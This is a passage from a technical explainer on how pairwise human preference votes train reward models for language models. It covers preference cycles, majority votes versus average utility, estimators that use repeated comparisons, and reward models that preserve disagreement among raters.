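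In the second stage, 269 new people judge all three pairs of each apparent cycle, which takes about 12,100 more comparisons. The new votes are essential because the developer used the first votes to select these triples, so those votes would exaggerate the evidence for a cycle. The developer accepts a cycle only if it runs in the same direction as in the first stage and each of its three majorities has at least 149 of the 269 votes. If people overall were evenly split on a pair, a given side would get at least 149 votes about 4% of the time. The chance of accepting a false cycle is therefore at most about 4% for any retested triple, and usually much lower.

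At $0.50 per comparison, the two stages cost about $9,800 in total. They would detect roughly half of the real cycles in which every majority is 60%. If the test found none, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such triples contain a cycle that strong. The test would often miss weaker cycles, but those also reduce a reward model's accuracy less.

If the same raters judged all three pairs in the second stage, the developer could see whether a cycle came from combining consistent individual rankings, as in Condorcet's paradox, or from individuals who gave cyclical answers. Asking each rater every question twice, with other questions in between, would help separate stable cycles from careless errors. Raters should also be able to declare a tie, since forced choices between nearly equal responses can create false cycles.

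Each prompt needs its own analysis, because averaging across prompts can hide cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on one prompt, and all three results are reversed on another, the averages show three ties. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a language model's moral choices. None of the model's 12 sets of choices fit a mixture of rankings, but their average did.

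The choice of statistical test also matters. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) deals with the condition that matters most for reward models. A nonsignificant result from a conventional test for violations may just mean there were too few votes. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, instead calculate how much more probable the data are under a transitive model than under an unrestricted one. They count a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

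Comparisons on randomly chosen prompts would show how common cycles are in ordinary use. To test whether cycles can occur at all, a developer could follow Tversky and write responses designed to provoke them, such as a series of answers in which each is slightly better written than the last but contains one more factual error.

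## If people want different things, what does the ranking measure?

Even when majority preferences contain no cycle, the response that wins most comparisons may not benefit people most, because a large group with a mild preference can outvote a smaller group with a strong one.

### A consistent majority against the average

Suppose 60% of users favour response A by 1.5 units and the other 40% favour response B by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who favours a response by x units picks it with probability σ(x). Average utility is the mean benefit over all users.

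| Users | Benefit of A over B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.5 | 82% |
| 40% | −3 | 5% |
| Average | −0.3 | 51% |

A wins 51% of comparisons, but B is better by 0.3 units on average. The votes understate strong preferences because the logistic function flattens at large differences. Doubling a preference from 1.5 to 3 units raises the chance of a matching vote only from 82% to 95%. A reward model trained on these votes would score A higher by 0.04, and more votes would only make that estimate more precise. Adding a response C that everyone likes least gives a consistent majority order of A, B, C, while the order by average utility is B, A, C.

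An option can win most comparisons no matter how much it harms a minority of users. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider an option that 70% of users favour by one unit of utility and that harms the other 30%. Even if those users lose 100 units each, the option still wins 51% of comparisons.

More decisive raters make the problem worse. If the log-odds of each rater's choice in the first example doubled, A would win 57% of comparisons, and if they halved, B would win 52%. When choices are noisy, the logistic function is close to a straight line, so vote shares roughly follow average utility.

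### Why one comparison per user isn't enough

Suppose every user in a second population favours A by 0.04 units, so that A again wins 51% of comparisons. B is better on average in the first population and A in the second, but if each user judges the pair only once, the votes look the same and recruiting more users won't help distinguish the two populations.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It puts each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that a user picks A over B with probability σ(β × difference in utility), where β is how sharply choices follow utility. In the paper's construction, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every response except that one.

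With β = 5, for example, the minority could be 2% of users, and the other 98% could get a benefit of 0.008 from each ordinary response. A vote between any two responses is then equally likely to go either way. The special response has an average utility of 0.02, about two and a half times that of the others, but the votes give no information about which response it is. With many responses, any method that sees one comparison per user will probably miss it.

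In general, no such method can guarantee an average utility closer to the best possible than a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this factor is 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. For a standard reward model, the factor is at most the square of the formula, or 6.4 for β = 5, when there is no limit on how far the language model may drift from the original. With such a limit, the factor can grow exponentially in β. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real populations come close to them.

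Asking each user several questions helps only if the method uses the answers differently. However many comparisons each user makes, the same lower bound applies to any method that avoids responses that lose a majority vote against every other response. To maximise average utility, a developer must sometimes choose such a response.

### Estimating utility from repeats

Asking the same user to repeat a comparison can show how strong that user's preference is. In the first example, A's supporters would pick A three times in a row 55% of the time, and B's supporters would do the same for B 86% of the time. Across all users, three votes in a row for B are more common than three for A (35% against 33%), although A wins more single votes.

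In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (October 2026), Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeats such a method needs. They rank language models by average utility across users and tasks. Their data consist of n contexts, each a randomly drawn user with one of that user's tasks. In each context, the user compares the same two models d times. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that β is known and the same for everyone, and that the d votes are independent given the user, task and pair. They don't assume any relationship between different users' utilities.

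In the paper, Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, not the distance of a win probability from one half.

The obvious method estimates the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over contexts. If the true difference in some context is 1, random variation in the votes can push the estimate below 1 but not above it, so the estimate is too low on average. With d repeats per context, this bias is about 1/√d, and adding contexts doesn't reduce it. To make it smaller than Δ, the developer needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats in every context.

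#### The harmonic-number correction

Without the limit, the maximum-likelihood estimate after W wins in d comparisons is (1/β) ln(W/(d − W)), which is infinite when the user always picks the same model. Aiyer and Shao replace it with

(1/β) × (H_W − H_(d − W))

where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is a harmonic number and H_0 = 0. For five comparisons and β = 1, the two formulas give:

| Votes for A | Maximum likelihood | Harmonic |
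|---|---|---|
| 5 | Infinite | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

With fewer than three votes for A, the values are the same with a minus sign. The correction works because the true utility difference equals an infinite sum,

(1/β) × Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where p is the user's chance of picking A. The average of the harmonic estimate is exactly the first d terms of this sum. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so on the order of ln(1/Δ) repeats are enough. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling them.

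For the 60–40 example (with β = 1 and differences of 1.5 and 3), the average harmonic estimate changes with the number of comparisons as follows, where positive values favour A:

| Comparisons per user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

Five comparisons per user is the minimum that puts B ahead, but it is a poor choice because the estimate is so close to zero. By a normal approximation, the developer would need about 50,000 users, or 250,000 comparisons, to reduce the chance of choosing wrongly to 5%, at a cost of about $125,000. With ten comparisons per user, the developer would need about 1,000 users, or 10,000 comparisons, at a cost of $5,000.

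#### Why fewer repeats can't work

If a user picks A with probability p, any particular sequence of d votes from that user, with w for A, has probability p^w (1 − p)^(d − w). This is a polynomial in p of degree d, so from d votes per user we can learn only the averages of p, p², …, p^d across the population, however many users take part. Average utility depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so those averages generally don't determine it.

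Aiyer and Shao use this to construct two populations with the same first d averages but the opposite order by average utility. The two populations that both gave A 51% of the votes are an example for d = 1. The largest gap such a pair can have depends on how well a polynomial of degree d can approximate the logarithm of the odds. This gap shrinks exponentially with d, so any method needs at least on the order of ln(1/Δ) repeats.

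#### A random number of repeats

A third method, named Russian roulette after an old simulation technique, draws a random number K for each context and asks for only K comparisons, up to a cap. It then estimates the utility difference as

(1/β) × Σ (A_k − B_k) / (k × P(K ≥ k)), over k = 1, …, K

Here A_k is 1 if the first k votes all favour A and 0 otherwise, and B_k is defined the same way for B. Dividing by P(K ≥ k) compensates for the contexts in which collection stopped earlier. If users have an 80% chance of getting each further question, the third term appears in 64% of contexts, so it is multiplied by 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56. Once a user has picked each model at least once, all later terms are zero and the developer can stop asking.

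The cap still has to grow with ln(1/Δ). The average number of comparisons per context doesn't grow with 1/Δ, but it does depend on β. In the version without a cap, the proof holds only if K averages more than 1/(1 − σ(β)), which is about 4 for β = 1 and 149 for β = 5. The harmonic method also needs many more repeats when β is large. By the error formula, keeping its bias below an eighth of a gap of 0.01, as the proof for the capped method requires, takes 18 repeats at β = 1 but about 640 at β = 5. The lower bound grows much less with β, so a better method for decisive users may exist.

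### What the experiments on Arena data show

In simulations with five models and strongly conflicting preferences, Aiyer and Shao looked for the smallest number of repeats that gives the right order with unlimited contexts. They checked only a fixed list of values, so the minimums they found are approximate.

| Δ | Obvious method | Harmonic | Random: average | Random: cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
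| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 | 12 |

They also built a population from 140,000 votes on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, fitted Bradley–Terry scores within each group, and used the scores of five models as utilities. They then set the models' average utilities by hand so that adjacent models were 0.005 apart, and simulated all the repeats.

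With the real mix of prompts, one comparison per context was enough for every method except a variant that uses a lookup table, which needed 16. Problems appeared only when the team shifted the mix at least 90% of the way towards one designed to mislead the obvious method. The obvious method then needed 96 repeats, and the harmonic method needed four.

This is weak evidence that single votes are safe in practice. Fitting one score per group of prompts averages out differences between users who ask similar questions. All the experiments used β = 1, so even a user who gets the greatest possible benefit from one model picks it only 73% of the time. Vote shares follow average utility closely in that range. If users were more decisive, vote shares would be more likely to conflict with average utility.

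Small gaps are expensive to detect in any case. With the misleading mix of prompts and 32 repeats per context, the harmonic method found the right order in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million. A million contexts would require 32 million comparisons, or $16 million at $0.50 each. The random method found the right order in only 64% of simulations with a million contexts, though it used far fewer comparisons.

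### Are a person's repeats independent?

The method treats a user's consistency as a sign of strong preference, but people may also be consistent because they remember their earlier answer. Gölz and colleagues allow for this by letting a user's answers to the same question be perfectly correlated in their model. When they are, every user looks certain, and the harmonic method ranks by the share of votes.

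Even partial memory can reverse the result. In the 60–40 example with five comparisons per user, the average estimate favours A again if more than about 23% of users repeat their first answer every time and the rest choose afresh. To reduce how much users remember, a developer could put days between repeats, mix in other questions and swap the order of the responses. A developer ranking language models could also generate new responses to the same task each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeats collected in this way are independent enough, and LM Arena has few repeats to learn from. Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 users cast its first 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

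Even independent repeats measure how consistently people choose rather than how much they benefit. Suppose B's supporters in the example gain only 1.5 units from B but read twice as carefully as everyone else. Their votes and repeats would look the same, yet A would be better by 0.3 units on average. Xing proves that, for any proposed set of values, some combination of attention and default tendencies explains the same win probabilities, so collecting more votes can't identify the true values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the wider problem of when pairwise data can identify the meaning of disagreement.

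Response times could replace repeated comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up at random until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so quick choices suggest strong preferences. If everyone has the same threshold and there are enough users, one timed choice from each anonymous user is sufficient to estimate average utility.

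The method performed well on synthetic data and on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Decision times are harder to measure when people compare language model responses, because they may spend most of the time reading. A cautious rater, who has a higher decision threshold and so takes longer to choose, would also look like someone with a weak preference.

### When majority votes do follow average utility

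A developer can avoid repeats by assuming that preferences are symmetric around the average. Aouad and colleagues require that for every person whose utility is above average by some amount, another person's is below average by the same amount. The response with the higher average utility then wins the majority vote on every pair. If two responses have the same average utility, symmetry splits the votes evenly, and raising one response's average utility can only increase its share.

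Standard Bradley–Terry training can still go wrong under this assumption, because it fits the vote shares as well as the order. When features are normally distributed, it effectively averages users' preferences, giving more weight to undecided users. The weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a user picks a given response. This is 0.149 for a user who favours the response by 1.5 units and 0.045 for one who favours it by 3.

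The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, instead chooses scores whose order matches as many votes as possible. It needs no repeats or rater identities, and it changes only the loss used in normal training. Its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four.

The team tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, based on survey answers from real Americans. GPT-4o-mini predicted each person's preferences on nearly 44,000 pairs of answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator's ranking differed from the average utilities on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% to 13% for standard training. The simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method seems to work despite some asymmetry. However, people simulated by one language model may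 differ less from one another than real people do.

It can't solve the 60–40 example, where it would choose A. This kind of asymmetry is plausible whenever a response slightly pleases most users and seriously harms a few.

A good fit to the votes doesn't show that the scores measure average utility either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, another ICML paper, give exact conditions for such a fit. Suppose that n(A, B) is how often a dataset has A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. A Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if and only if each response to a prompt has a positive number h such that

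n(A, B) / n(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

If the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt, a response's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of the chosen responses to its share of the rejected ones. A response that makes up 20% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones scores ln 4, or about 1.39. Independence fails, for example, when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

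If no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, training finds the closest one. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they didn't. But with only responses A and B, a Bradley–Terry model fits the 60–40 example perfectly and still scores A higher.

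### Reward models that keep disagreement

Some methods train reward models to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. The simplest change is to train on soft labels. With the usual loss, this is equivalent to training on every vote separately, so one rating per pair is enough in theory. However, a reward model with one score per response can represent disagreement only by moving the scores closer together. It gives two responses nearly equal scores both when everyone is indifferent between them and when two groups strongly disagree.

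#### Predicted variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a model that predicts two numbers for each response: the average reward r and the standard deviation s of rewards around it. If rewards follow independent normal distributions, the win probability is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the disagreement.

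Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether it is above a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above the low one and 50% above the high one. Its average reward is then 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% put it above the low threshold and 50% still put it above the high one, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

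In the experiments, other reward models or language models supplied the quality labels. Adding labels from a strong reward model raised the accuracy of a small model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to 82.1% on the RewardBench benchmark, but lowered it from 57.7% to 56.3% on another benchmark, PPE-P. An ordinary model with soft labels scored 59.3% on PPE-P. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from copying the stronger model rather than from measuring human disagreement.

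#### Ensembles calibrated to the share of raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the models that score one higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but the paper proves that on the order of 1/ε models are enough for an average squared error of ε. Its training method adds one model at a time, fits it to the remaining error and then adjusts all the weights.

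Sampling error in the observed shares adds the average of p(1 − p)/m to the measured squared error, where p is the true share for a pair and m is the number of ratings per pair. At p = 0.7, that is 0.21 with one rating and 0.021 with ten. The addition is the same for every ensemble, so in theory even one rating per pair is enough to identify the best one.

Ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single model that always predicts 0% or 100% for a pair. This is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict probabilities in between, such as 70%. The main advantage of an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate language model on each reward model, then show users several answers or let them choose the version they like.

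| Reward model | Ratings per pair in theory | Ratings per pair in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 1 | 3 for overall shares, 20 to 50 to recognise disputed items |
| Predicted variance | 1, plus two quality labels per response | About 3 to 10 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 1 | 3.5 to 10 on average |

The figures for soft labels come from Kohli's experiment with sentence pairs, and no study has found the minimum for the other two. Collecting several ratings per item on part of the data is still useful, because a developer can then check directly whether the predicted disagreement matches the votes.

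These models don't determine whose preferences should count for more. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example in which half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled votes are evenly split on every pair, and all three responses have an average utility of 1/2. But A and C each leave half the population with nothing, while B gives everyone 1/2. Maximising either the worst-off group's utility or the product of the two groups' utilities would therefore favour B. To apply either rule, Zhong and colleagues need to know each rater's group, so the developer has to record it when collecting the votes.
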